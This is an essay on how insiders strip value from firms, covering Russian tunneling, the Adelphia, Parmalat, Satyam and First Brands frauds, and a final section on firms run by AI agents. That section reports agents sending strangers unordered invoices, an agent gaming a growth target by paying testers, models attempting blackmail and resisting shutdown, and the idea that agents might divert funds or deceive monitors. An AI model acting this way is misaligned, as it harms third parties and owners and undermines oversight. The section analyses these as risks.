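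In the example, Mr. James owns 60 percent of a listed company and 90 percent of a chain of hardware stores. He proposes that the listed company spend cash equal to a tenth of its assets on the chain's unused trucks. For every $100 the listed company overpays, he loses $60 through it and gains $90 through the chain.

The index runs from 0 to 1. Half of it covers what must happen before the purchase, such as disclosure, an independent review and a vote by shareholders with no stake in the deal. The other half covers what shareholders can do afterwards, such as find out about the deal, sue, obtain evidence and have a court cancel it. Scores in 2003 ranged from 0.08 in Ecuador to 1.00 in Singapore. Common law countries averaged 0.66 and civil law countries 0.35.

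Countries differ in how they protect shareholders when a company makes a purchase in which its controlling shareholder has a personal stake. In Britain, disinterested shareholders must approve the purchase after reading an independent adviser's opinion, but they will find it hard to challenge the purchase in court later. In the American state of Delaware, the board can approve it without a shareholder vote, but if directors with a stake in the deal take part, the board may have to prove in court that the price and the process were fair. In Italy, disinterested directors approve the purchase, and the controlling shareholder can't be held liable if he abstains.

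After allowing for income and the speed of the courts, a country that scored half a point higher had a stock market larger by about 42 percent of GDP, compared with an average of 59 percent. Its typical premium for a controlling block was about 9 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 11 percent. Heavier fines and prison terms for self-dealing showed no such benefit, though Djankov and colleagues had no data on how often courts imposed them. *Self‐dealing Regulations, Ownership Wedge, and Corporate Valuation*, a study of 4,634 firms in 22 countries, found that rules on disclosure and shareholder approval were associated with higher firm value and public penalties with lower value. Governments may have written harsh penalties because self-dealing was already a problem.

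The index depends on debatable judgments about the law. Djankov and colleagues gave Britain full marks for letting shareholders sue on the company's behalf, although they accept that such suits are difficult there. They scored France as if the chief executive could approve the deal alone, while noting that French companies almost always ask their shareholders. They designed the index to answer the criticism that an earlier one was an ad hoc collection of rules. They separately revised the earlier index to address coding mistakes and unclear definitions that critics had found. In *Constraining Dominant Shareholders’ Self-Dealing*, Conac, Enriques and Gelter describe a wider problem with such comparisons, the temptation to judge every country's law against one country's, typically that of the United States.

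The statistical results also change when other measures are added. When Djankov and colleagues added a measure of tax evasion, the index still predicted the premium for control but no longer predicted the size of the stock market. When they added a measure of what companies must disclose in a share prospectus, the index was no longer statistically significant. They also based the scores on the assumption that Mr. James follows every procedure the law requires, so the index is of little use for judging what happens when an insider holds a shareholder meeting and ignores the judge's order about who may vote.

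### Profits hidden from both the tax office and the owners

Shareholders can't use any of these rights if they don't know what their firm earns. In the 1990s many Russian firms kept two sets of books, one for the tax office and a private one that recorded where the money had gone. Outside owners saw figures based on the tax books. Even a manager who stole nothing had reason to keep two sets, because taxes could exceed the firm's profit.

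Barter made profits even harder to trace. Suppose a steel mill swaps steel worth $10 million for coal worth $6 million from an insider's company, and both sides record the exchange at $6 million. The insider has gained $4 million, but no money has left the mill and its accounts show a balanced trade. To detect the loss, an outsider would need to know the quality and local price of both goods. Firms also had an innocent reason to barter, because the tax office could collect arrears much more easily from a company's bank account than from a trainload of coal.

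The secrecy also discouraged shareholders from complaining. At a tax rate of 30 percent, a shareholder who proved that the firm had hidden $100 million of profit would also have proved that it owed $30 million in tax, plus penalties. The shareholder would bear part of that bill, perhaps without recovering anything from the insider.

The oil company Sibneft is the main example in *Theft and taxes*. One of its production subsidiaries sold oil for $2.20 a barrel, when oil fetched about $7.20 in Russia and $13.50 abroad after taxes and export costs. Sibneft paid only 2.6 percent of its reported profit in tax. Most of its exports went through Runicom, a trading company linked to Roman Abramovich, the businessman who reportedly controlled Sibneft. Sibneft owned no shares in Runicom, although Runicom owned some in Sibneft. If the aim had been to save tax for all shareholders, Sibneft would have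 owned Runicom so that they could share its profits.

### Tax inspectors as protection for shareholders

In the diversion model, an insider who owns half of a firm takes 32.5 percent of its profit when c is 2 and the tax rate is 30 percent. If tax inspectors make diversion twice as costly for him, he takes only about 16 percent. For each dollar of profit on their shares, outside owners then receive 59 cents instead of 47, even though the tax on that dollar rises from 20 cents to 25. They gain because the state takes only 30 percent of a dollar that the insider reports, but he keeps all of a dollar he hides.

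Russia provided a test in July 2000, when Putin's government published a list of the worst corporate tax offenders and singled out Sibneft. Tax police raided the offices of Sibneft and its export trader the next month. Sibneft then stopped selling through Runicom. In 2001 it also paid $1,800 in shares for two previously undisclosed trading companies that had earned $300 million the year before. It paid its first dividends, including almost $1 billion in 2001, about two-thirds of what its shares had been worth before the crackdown.

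Most of that dividend went to the insiders, who reportedly held more than 80 percent of the shares. They may also have wanted to raise the share price before selling some of their stake, as other oligarchs did. With evidence from only one company, we can't separate the effect of these motives from that of fear of the tax police.

The evidence from other companies is somewhat better. Desai, Dyck and Zingales compared the prices of voting and nonvoting shares before and after the crackdown. The premium for voting shares, which reflects the value of control, fell by 13.7 percentage points at oil, gas and other extractive companies, the main targets. It fell by only 2.6 points elsewhere, which was not statistically significant. Oil companies that had reported the least revenue per barrel also gained the most when the government announced new enforcement, though this test covered very few companies.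 This comparison of firms within one country is more convincing than an index of 72 legal systems, but it lacks the clear change of rules and the larger sample of the Bulgarian evidence.

Tax enforcement protects owners only if officials are trying to collect tax rather than seize the company. It can also fail if an insider bribes inspectors to overlook what he takes. Stephan's *Taxation and expropriation* describes the later tax cases against Yukos as expropriation by litigation. In the model, the threat of nationalization works like a higher tax rate, so owners who expect such cases have more reason to hide profits.

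### The press

Newspapers can reveal a transfer without waiting for a court. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) studied governance abuses at Russian companies between 1999 and 2002. During that period Hermitage, Browder's investment fund, urged British and American newspapers to report abuses at companies whose shares it held. Companies were more likely to reverse an abuse if those newspapers covered it.

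Journalists might have chosen the abuses that companies were most likely to reverse anyway. To address this, the researchers predicted coverage from the shares Hermitage already owned at the start of the period. Publicity seems to have worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by pushing regulators and politicians to act. Both depend on someone having power over the insider, such as a foreign investor whose money he still wants.

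Cross-country studies give conflicting results on the press. In Dyck and Zingales's study, newspaper circulation was one of the two measures that best explained the value of control. When Djankov and colleagues tested it alongside their index, it predicted the number of listed firms but not the premium for control.

### Seeing, proving and reversing a transfer

To recover what an insider has taken, outside owners have to notice the transfer, prove that it was wrongful and get it reversed. Suppose they have an 80 percent chance of noticing a transfer, a 50 percent chance of proving their case if they notice it, and a 20 percent chance of getting the money back if they prove it. They would recover the money only 8 percent of the time. Perfect disclosure would raise this to 10 percent, while a 60 percent chance of getting the money back after proving the case would raise it to 24 percent.

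Company law in 2003 was also weakest at reversing transactions. On Djankov and colleagues' scale, the average country scored 0.56 for both disclosure in regular company reports and access to evidence, but only 0.19 for the power to cancel a transaction. In about two-thirds of civil law countries, shareholders could not cancel the truck purchase if Mr. James had followed the rules.

The worst cases described so far failed at different stages:

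| Case | Could outsiders see it? | Could they prove it? | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian firms that went dark | Mostly not after delisting | Often no rule had been broken | No |
| Czech funds that insiders emptied | Often too late | In Kožený's case, after 14 years | Hard, with Kožený abroad |
| Yukos subsidiaries in 1999 | Yes | One judge let them vote | No, the organisers ignored him |
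| Hermitage's companies | Yes, after some months | Partly, in court | No, the register stayed changed |

Better disclosure might have protected many Czech savers, because a fund's manager could sell its shares before the savers knew anything was wrong. It would have done little for the outside owners of the Yukos subsidiaries, who knew about the share issues before the meetings took place. They needed a court whose orders the company had to obey. Captured courts and registries left many victims of raiders in the same position.

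Bulgaria's reform worked largely because shareholders no longer had to go through all three stages. They received their warrants before the company issued any shares, and the regulator checked the freezeout price before the insider could buy them out. Russia's securities commission acted similarly at Sidanko in 1998 by blocking the insiders' bond issue instead of leaving shareholders to sue afterwards.

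Cash-flow tunneling is much harder to check in advance. A company rarely issues shares, but it may buy supplies every day, and shareholders can't vote on each purchase. They usually have to find the overpriced contracts afterwards and persuade a court that the prices were unfair. This may be why Bulgarian insiders turned to this method once they could no longer use the others.

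## Adelphia, Parmalat and Satyam: large losses under working courts and auditors

Outside owners can't check every contract a firm signs, so they rely on auditors. Adelphia in the United States, Parmalat in Italy and Satyam in India all had international auditing firms, and their insiders couldn't simply ignore a judge's order. The insiders still deceived investors for years, largely by forging the papers that the auditors checked. Much of the billions in reported losses was money that had never existed.

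### Adelphia: shares bought with the company's own credit

John Rigas founded Adelphia, one of the largest American cable television companies, and took it public in 1986. His family kept control, partly through shares that carried ten votes each. His son Timothy was chief financial officer and, until 2001, chaired the board's audit committee. Most of what follows comes from the Department of Justice's *Rigas v. United States*, which sets out what prosecutors proved at trial.

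The family also owned cable companies privately. Adelphia managed them and pooled their cash with its own. Any family member could approve a withdrawal, and nobody signed a promissory note. The family took well over $200 million this way. Nearly all of it went to repay margin loans (money borrowed against shares), and more than $3 million paid for a relative's film.

The family's share purchases involved much larger sums. Adelphia kept selling new securities to pay for acquisitions, which would have diluted the family's votes. To prevent this, the family bought $1.6 billion of securities in nine offerings between 1998 and 2002, although they didn't have the money. At first they borrowed the money to pay Adelphia, then had Adelphia use that cash to pay off other family debts. Later they paid no cash for the securities.

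The later purchases relied on bank loans that Adelphia and the family's companies shared. Either side could draw on a loan, and each was liable for the whole of it. In its *Complaint* (2002), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that for one purchase, in January 2000, Adelphia drew $368 million from a shared loan and used it to repay its own older debts. Adelphia allegedly recorded the new debt on a family company's books, then issued $368 million of shares to a family partnership. Its reported debt fell as if the family had paid for the shares, although it still owed the banks just as much.

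Staff also wrote a receipt for $375 million that the partnership had never paid. When the auditor, Deloitte, examined a similar deal from October 2001, staff gave it fake loan notices and receipts. By then Deloitte already knew something about the shared loans and had recommended that Adelphia disclose how much the family's companies had borrowed, but the managers refused and Deloitte gave way.

Adelphia also misled analysts about the business itself. According to the SEC, it counted 60,000 customers of its home security service as cable subscribers. It overpaid two suppliers for converter boxes, and they returned the extra money as advertising support. Adelphia recorded the overpayment as investment and the refund as revenue, which raised its reported earnings.

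On 27 March 2002 Adelphia admitted to about $2.3 billion of debt that it had left off its balance sheet. Its shares fell from about $20 to 79 cents by early June, and it filed for bankruptcy that month. The SEC alleged that, after the admission, insiders secretly used another $174 million of the company's money to repay the Rigas family's margin loans.

### What Adelphia's owners got back

Time Warner and Comcast bought nearly all of Adelphia's operations for $17.6 billion in 2006, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. By the SEC's count, Adelphia had owed about $16.3 billion in June 2002, and holders of $1.6 billion of preferred stock also ranked ahead of ordinary shareholders. The ordinary shareholders got nothing from the bankruptcy, though for a time it looked as though they might receive something.

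If the family had really paid for its securities and left the cash pool alone, Adelphia would have had about $1.8 billion more. Ignoring interest and legal costs, that would have left roughly $1.5 billion for ordinary shareholders. Insiders could therefore wipe out the shareholders by taking about a tenth of what the company later sold for, because lenders had first claim on the rest.

The family gave up more than 95 percent of its assets to the government. In 2012 the authorities paid victims $728 million on about 8,500 claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Distribution Of More Than $728 Million To Victims* (2012). Shareholders had lost more than $4 billion at market prices. They shared the fund with other investors, but even the whole fund would have covered only about 18 percent of their losses, ten years after the collapse.

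A jury convicted John and Timothy Rigas in 2004. After an appeal court overturned one of the bank fraud counts, the trial judge reduced their sentences from 15 and 20 years to 12 and 17. For sentencing, the judge needed only a reasonable estimate that the fraud had cost investors at least $100 million. According to the Department of Justice's *BRIEF FOR THE UNITED STATES IN OPPOSITION*, a fall of 50 cents a share was enough to reach that figure. So the court never had to work out how much of the $4 billion loss the fraud had caused.

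### Parmalat's account at Bank of America

Calisto Tanzi founded the Italian dairy company Parmalat and was its chairman and chief executive. In its *First Amended Complaint* against the company, the SEC described how he and the finance chief, Fausto Tonna, hid losses from as early as 1995. They moved bad debts to shell companies that Parmalat owned, and the shells recorded invented assets to fill the gap. The most important shell was Bonlat, set up in the Cayman Islands in 1998 with about €1.5 billion of assets that didn't exist. Tonna later admitted that all of Bonlat's assets were invented.

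The SEC alleged that Parmalat also sent about €350 million to Tanzi family businesses between 1997 and 2003, roughly 70 percent of it in 2001 and 2002. Parmalat recorded the payments as money owed to it, then used forgeries to make the borrowers look like unrelated companies.

Some investors noticed that Parmalat kept borrowing although it claimed to hold more and more cash. When they asked about this in 2001, the company replied in writing that the cash was "readily available". By the end of 2002, it reported €3.95 billion of cash and securities in a Bonlat account at Bank of America in New York.

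Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, accepted a document dated 6 March 2003 that appeared to confirm the balance. Italian prosecutors said forgers had used a scanner to produce the bank's papers, according to The CFO's *Parmalat*. The bank told Grant Thornton on 17 December that Bonlat had no account there, CFO's *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reports. Parmalat made this public two days later and filed for bankruptcy protection on 24 December. Its credit rating fell from investment grade to default in four days.

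Parmalat's debt turned out to be at least €14.3 billion, compared with a reported €6.4 billion, and its net worth was about minus €11.2 billion. If it had no other liabilities, its assets were worth about €3.1 billion, which would have repaid lenders roughly 22 cents on the euro and left nothing for shareholders.

Parmalat left bankruptcy protection in 2005 and pursued claims against the banks and auditors it blamed for its collapse. Bank of America paid it $100 million in 2009 (JURIST, *Parmalat and Bank of America reach $100 million settlement*, 2009), though the bank said it had lost about $450 million in the collapse. An American judge dismissed three lawsuits against the bank and Grant Thornton (Courthouse News, *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed*).

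A Milan court sentenced Tanzi to ten years in December 2008. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented investors, reports that he received an 18-year sentence and served just over two years of it before moving to house arrest.

### Satyam's invented cash

Satyam was an Indian information technology company whose shares also traded in New York. According to the SEC, its managers created more than 6,000 false invoices, which added about $1.1 billion to reported revenue over roughly five years.

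An invented sale first appears in the accounts as money that a customer owes. If it stays there for months, an auditor may ask why the customer hasn't paid. Satyam's staff therefore forged bank statements showing that the money had arrived. But the imaginary cash stayed in the accounts and grew every year. It eventually made up half of the company's total assets, according to Computerworld.

In December 2008 Satyam announced that it would buy two property and construction companies from the family of its chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, for $1.6 billion. Shareholders protested, and the company dropped the plan within a day. The deal looked like ordinary self-dealing, in which insiders sell their own assets to their firm at an inflated price.

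Raju confessed to the fraud on 7 January 2009. Satyam had reported over $1 billion in cash but had only $66 million, according to SEC Actions' *RIDING A TIGER*. Raju described the purchase as a last attempt to replace the fictitious assets with real ones. If that is true, his family would have traded real companies for money that mostly didn't exist, which is closer to propping than to tunneling. His own statement is the only evidence for this, and shareholders had good reason to object either way.

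The Indian government took over the company (Associated Press, 2011) and replaced its board. In April 2009 Tech Mahindra, another Indian technology company, won an auction for control. An Indian court convicted Raju and nine others in 2015 and sentenced him to seven years, but he soon got bail while he appealed.

American shareholders settled their lawsuit against Satyam in 2011, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Satyam itself paid $125 million, so investors who still owned its shares in 2011 were in effect compensating earlier ones.

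### Money taken and money that never existed

A simplified example shows why these two sums differ. A firm is worth $60 million but reports an extra $40 million of cash that doesn't exist, so its shares trade at $100 million in total. Insiders steal $5 million. When the theft and the false cash are discovered, the shares fall to $55 million. An investor who bought all the shares for $100 million has lost $45 million, but only $5 million of that left the firm. The other $40 million went to whoever sold the shares at the inflated price, who may have been honest investors or the insiders themselves.

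| Company | What went to insiders | What the accounts got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adelphia | Over $200 million in cash, and $1.6 billion of securities they didn't properly pay for | $2.3 billion of debt left out |
| Parmalat | About €350 million | Net worth overstated by €13.3 billion |
| Satyam | About $300 million from share dealings, by the regulator's first estimate | Over $1 billion of cash that didn't exist |

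The amount allegedly paid to the Tanzi businesses is less than 3 percent of the error in Parmalat's net worth. Lenders had in fact lent Parmalat the billions it owed them, so their losses were real. But the SEC's account suggests that Parmalat used much of that money to cover its own losses, so the lenders' losses weren't mainly due to tunneling.

The figure for Satyam is the least certain. In 2014 India's securities regulator ordered Raju and his associates to give up about 18.5 billion rupees they had gained by dealing in Satyam's shares while the price was inflated. It lowered the amount after appeals. Money from share sales comes from the buyers, not the company, and Raju said in his confession that he had taken nothing from Satyam.

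Adelphia is closest to the tunneling described in earlier sections. The hidden debt was real, and the false entries concealed real transfers of securities and cash. By the prosecutors' figures, family entities owed Adelphia a net $3.2 billion, including the shifted debt. Some of this could be recovered because the family still had cable systems it had bought or upgraded with Adelphia's money.

### Evidence supplied by the insiders

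An auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance because the bank has no reason to lie about it. This works only if the reply comes from the bank. At Parmalat the auditors relied on a forged reply. In 2011 the SEC sanctioned five Indian affiliates of the auditing firm PwC for repeatedly deficient audits of Satyam. The affiliates had let Satyam's managers send the requests to the banks and bring back the replies.

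Lenders and rating agencies then relied on the audited accounts, and shareholders were partly reassured by the lenders and agencies. If an auditor, a lender and a rating agency each have an even chance of spotting a false balance from evidence they gather separately, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same forged letter, with an even chance that the forgery is spotted, they will miss it half the time. Russian raiders exploited the same weakness in official records.

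Forgery only partly explains why auditors and investors didn't stop these frauds. Deloitte asked Adelphia for better disclosure, then backed down. Parmalat's investors asked the right question but accepted the company's answer. A phone call to Bank of America's New York office in March 2003 might have exposed the missing account nine months earlier.

### First Brands: billions in debt and a founder under indictment

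First Brands, an American car-parts maker, went bankrupt in September 2025. Four months later, federal prosecutors in Manhattan indicted its founder, Patrick James. They allege that he obtained billions of dollars in loans by deception between 2018 and 2025, according to Parlato's *Who Really Killed First Brands?* (2026). A later instalment, *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5* (2026), puts the company's debts at $11 billion and reports that two executives have confessed to the fraud. Parlato, whose series is sympathetic to James, questions whether James directed the fraud or merely owned the company.

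The executives' confessions are strong evidence of fraud, but they don't establish what James knew or did. Executives who cooperate with prosecutors may also hope for lighter sentences. No verdict in James's case had been reported by late August 2026. If prosecutors are right, the victims were mainly lenders, as they are in looting.

The company's advisers planned to pay creditors in the bankruptcy by suing insiders and business partners, and expected to recover about $2 billion by the end of 2028. On 24 August 2026 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan because it would take too long to pay the creditors who had to be paid first. Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7* reports that he turned the case into a liquidation, which puts a trustee in charge of the lawsuits.

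Lenders had put $1.1 billion into a rescue loan that was first in line for repayment. Weeks before the ruling, the loan was quoted at about 16 cents on the dollar, according to Claims Journal's *First Brands Bankruptcy-Payout Plan Rejected by Federal Judge* (2026). That price implied that the lenders behind it would recover little or nothing. The judge has not decided whether the insiders and partners owe anything, and some of the creditors who opposed the plan are among the defendants.

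### What working courts changed

The Rigas family still had voting control of Adelphia in May 2002, but family members resigned when a committee of three outside directors asked them to. At the Yukos subsidiaries three years earlier, the people running a shareholder meeting had ignored a judge. American insiders, by contrast, knew that a court would enforce the directors' decision or the lenders' claims, so their votes were worth much less once the fraud was public.

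Prosecutors and judges could also take the insiders' own property. The Rigases gave up assets worth an estimated $1.5 billion, according to Next TV's *Adelphia, Rigases Settle With SEC for $715M*. Khodorkovsky's group, by contrast, kept the shares it had gained by diluting other shareholders and later profited enormously from them. Punishment was slower in India, where Raju was convicted six years after he confessed.

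Satyam's quick sale protected value that no lawsuit could have recovered. Most of a technology services company's value lies in its staff and customer contracts, and Satyam could have lost both within months. The new board found a buyer in about three months. By contrast, First Brands' advisers spent months selling its assets and closing its operations.

Frauds on this scale also seem to be rarer where enforcement is strong, at least judging by the value of control. Dyck and Zingales found that value to be low in the United States and much higher in Italy, which makes Parmalat look less like an exception.

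Working courts helped outsiders prove and reverse a transfer much more than they helped them see it. Adelphia disclosed its hidden debt in its own earnings report, a bank's reply exposed Parmalat's missing account, and Satyam's fraud came out in a confession. No regulator seems to have found any of these frauds first. The delay was expensive at Parmalat, where Bonlat's worthless assets grew from about $2 billion at the end of 2001 to about $7 billion a year later while investors were still buying Parmalat's bonds.

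## What carries over to firms run by AI agents, and what does not

The insiders at Adelphia, Parmalat and Satyam stood to gain from the frauds. Some firms now leave ordinary business decisions to AI agents, language-model programs that can plan, write emails and make payments on their own. The owners of these firms have lost money too, but the known losses so far come from poor decisions.

### How AI-run firms do now

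Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run shops, cafés and vending machines. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench* in December 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The businesses competed for profit, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
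|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $311 |

Together the businesses lost $2,742, or 18 percent of their starting money, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra lost the least because it was the least active. It spent little on advertising and turned customers away because it read a delivery rule too strictly. Fable made nearly all the sales but spent too much on ads. Only 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its ads bought anything, compared with about 4 percent at a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that 4 percent and the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, its five businesses would have lost roughly $70 in total instead of $1,013.

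A person might well have lost money in the first 77 hours too, so established businesses are a fairer test. The San Francisco startup Skyfall AI bought three small digital businesses and put a network of agents called Steve in charge of them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that since the purchase, monthly revenue has risen 127.7 percent at one business and fallen 3 percent at another, while the third is too new to judge. These figures come from Skyfall and cover revenue, which can rise while profit falls. A human owner also approves the most important decisions, so it's unclear how much of the result is due to the agents.

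Agents make money in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. As of September 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with $15,515 on average. The research group Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. In its first month it spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of the money went on setting up the café, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs, which runs the experiment, thinks the agent lost track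 of earlier orders once they no longer fitted into its working memory. In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The best news for owners comes from a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that the first agent to run a shop there lost money. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the current agent. He has an interest in saying so, and a vending machine is a very simple business.

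### Waste, error or diversion

None of these accounts describes an agent moving the firm's money to itself or to someone it secretly worked for. The café lost money on supplies it didn't need, and the December businesses lost it mostly on advertising. Johnson and colleagues exclude bad management like this from their definition of tunneling.

Some customers did take value from AI-run shops. Anthropic's employees goaded their AI shopkeeper into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated another vending agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The business was tiny, but it lost nearly everything without anyone forging a document or winning a shareholder vote. The people who benefited had no control over the firm, so this wasn't tunneling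 either.

Other agents tried to take money from strangers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Two sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs halted both runs and voided the invoices. The seven agents earned no outside revenue. They spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and running the models cost about another $2,800.

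If anyone had paid those invoices, the money would have gone to the firm, and the owner would have gained at the strangers' expense, at least until refunds and lawsuits began. So the test shows that an agent can be dishonest on its owner's behalf, which is a different problem from stealing from the owner.

All of this is weak evidence that agents wouldn't tunnel. The tests involved small sums and mostly short periods, and the people running them were paying attention. They had also told the agents to make a profit, and the agents had no obvious use for money outside the business.

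### The diversion model without shares

In the diversion model, an insider with a share α of the firm takes a fraction (1 − α)/c of the profits, where c measures how quickly diversion becomes wasteful. An AI agent owns no shares, so α is 0 and the fraction is 1/c, limited only by the waste that diversion causes.

| c | Taken by an insider with 10% | Taken by an agent with no shares |
|---|---|---|
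| 2 | 45% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 91% |
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

It makes little difference that an AI agent owns no shares in the firm it runs. Many hired human managers own almost none of their firm, and they don't usually strip it of its value. A near-total loss requires a low c, as it does with human insiders.

The calculation also assumes that the agent gains from each dollar it takes. That is reasonable for a person, who can spend the money on almost anything, but it needs to be justified for an AI agent.

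The model works without the assumption. Suppose an agent chooses as if a dollar left in the firm were worth r times as much as a dollar diverted to some other use. Its total payoff is then r(1 − s) + s − c × s²/2, where s is the fraction it diverts. This is the insider's formula with r in place of α, so the agent diverts a fraction (1 − r)/c, or nothing if r is 1 or more. La Porta and colleagues wrote the model for human shareholders, and extending it to AI agents is an untested inference.

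| r | Taken when c = 2 | Taken when c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |

An agent with no use for money outside the firm belongs in the last row, however weak the law is. Human insiders belong there only if they own the whole firm or have strong morals. So in principle, training an agent well could protect owners better than any block of shares does.

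Nobody can look up r for an AI agent. A share register shows how much of a firm an insider owns, but an agent's goals come from its training data, rewards, instructions and situation, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*, a legal study of AI-run companies. They compare this to house-training a puppy, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still think it can in the bedroom. An agent could likewise have an r above 1 for the decisions its developers tested and below 1 for others.

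### What could replace the wish for money

An agent might divert a firm's money to pursue another goal. Arbel and colleagues argue that any goal-directed agent needs resources, above all the computing power it runs on. They warn that a manager with the wrong goals and broad permissions could take a firm's resources for its own projects. As evidence that models can develop such goals, they cite simulations in which models facing conflicting goals sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information. Researchers designed those simulations to create conflict, and none involved stripping a firm of its assets.

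How much such an agent would take depends on its goal. If $5,000 of computing would complete the goal, the agent has no reason to take more, even from a firm worth $1 million. Most human insiders have no such limit, because more money is always useful to them. The same would be true of an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much progress as possible on a research problem.

An agent might also serve a hidden beneficiary other than the owners, such as a dishonest employee who writes its instructions or a supplier that trained it to favour the supplier's own products. The motive is then an ordinary human one, but the scale is new. In Russia each stripped company needed its own insider, while one model can run thousands of firms, and a bias in the model would affect all of them.

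The third possibility is a badly specified target, and there is a real example of this. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to grow a small iPhone app "as much as possible". When it couldn't get its advertising accounts to work, it arranged a $99.50 campaign with a user-testing service that gave the testers a reason to buy the app, so the business was paying people to be its customers. Its cash fell from $350 to $250.50, it gained five users, and its revenue was zero. The agent kept nothing for itself, whereas a person who did the same to earn a bonus would have received the bonus.

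Owners who lose money this way have no stolen assets to look for. In some cases their losses are also limited, since an agent trying to gain users has no reason to sell the firm's patents. But an agent whose target metric is easy to raise by spending money could spend everything available to it.

### Seven conditions compared

Insiders in the 1990s needed more than a motive to cause near-total losses. The table compares the main conditions. Claims in the rest of this comparison that name no source are inferences from the historical cases, not findings about AI-run firms.

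| Condition | How an agent resembles a human insider | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | It may have another use for the firm's resources | It doesn't consume what it takes, and may have no other goal |
| Stake | It bears none of the owners' losses | Training can make it favour the owners' profit anyway |
| Time horizon | Its owners may replace it at any time | Its successor may be a copy with the same goals |
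| A place to put assets | It can pay a company that a person owns | It can't hold title in its own name |
| Visibility | Owners may read only the summaries it writes | Software can log every action |
| Proof | A record of a payment doesn't show that the price was fair | A sole owner can switch it off without proving anything |
| Records and courts | It may keep the accounts and the passwords | It has no votes, and no standing in court |

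### Time horizon

Human insiders have more reason to strip a firm if they expect to lose control of it. Many AI agents are also likely to lose control of the firms they run, because developers release better models every few months and owners switch to them.

It may or may not matter to an agent whether its successor has the same goals. Arbel and colleagues discuss an experiment in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. If an agent's behaviour depends on whether its copies survive, replacing it with a copy wouldn't shorten its horizon, but replacing it with a rival company's model would.

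Owners can also shorten an agent's horizon by accident. Under the instructions for *Vending-Bench 2*, only the agent's bank balance after one year counts. In a real firm with the same target, an agent could sell a $1,000 coffee machine for $300 on the last day, which would raise its score by $300 but lose the owner $700. A better target would include the value of the equipment, but somebody would have to estimate it. At the American thrifts, the owners' payouts depended on valuations supplied by friendly appraisers.

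Owners of AI-run firms are worse off in one respect. An insider with private wealth can use it to prop up a troubled firm, but an agent with no money of its own can't.

### Where the assets could go

A human who tunnels usually has a company ready to receive the assets. Under current law, an AI agent can't own a company, a bank account or a building. It could still have the firm pay a business that belongs to a person, but that person would have legal title to the assets and could keep them, and the agent couldn't sue.

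Legal title matters less for resources that the agent uses up at once. An agent that spends the firm's money on computing power for another project doesn't need to store anything, and the owners can't recover the computing power once it has been used. They could only ask the supplier for a refund, and a supplier that had provided the service in good faith would probably refuse.

This suggests that AI agents are less likely than human insiders to take factories or shares and more likely to run up bills. A firm's cash and credit limit the bills it can run up, so the physical assets of an AI-run factory would be safer than the money of an AI-run trading business. The Czech investment funds were like the trading business, since their managers could sell a fund's shares within days.

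### Seeing and proving a transfer

Bottleneck Labs saved every message, screenshot and action of its seven agents. Owners of Czech funds and Yukos subsidiaries never had such complete records. But the warning still came from outside the company, which halted the agent responsible for most of the invoices after people who had received its emails complained.

The reason may be volume. The seven agents made 27,053 calls to software tools in 72 hours. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 75 hours to read them. Owners can have another AI system do the reading, which helps if that system gets its evidence from an outside source, such as the firm's bank. If it relies on records written by the agents it is checking, it can be deceived, as Parmalat's auditors were by the forged confirmation.

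A full log also can't show what a service was worth, which is the hardest question. If the firm paid $6 million for the service, the log can show the payment, who approved it and what reasons the agent gave. Outside investors had the same trouble valuing Coca-Cola's syrup, although both companies' accounts were available.

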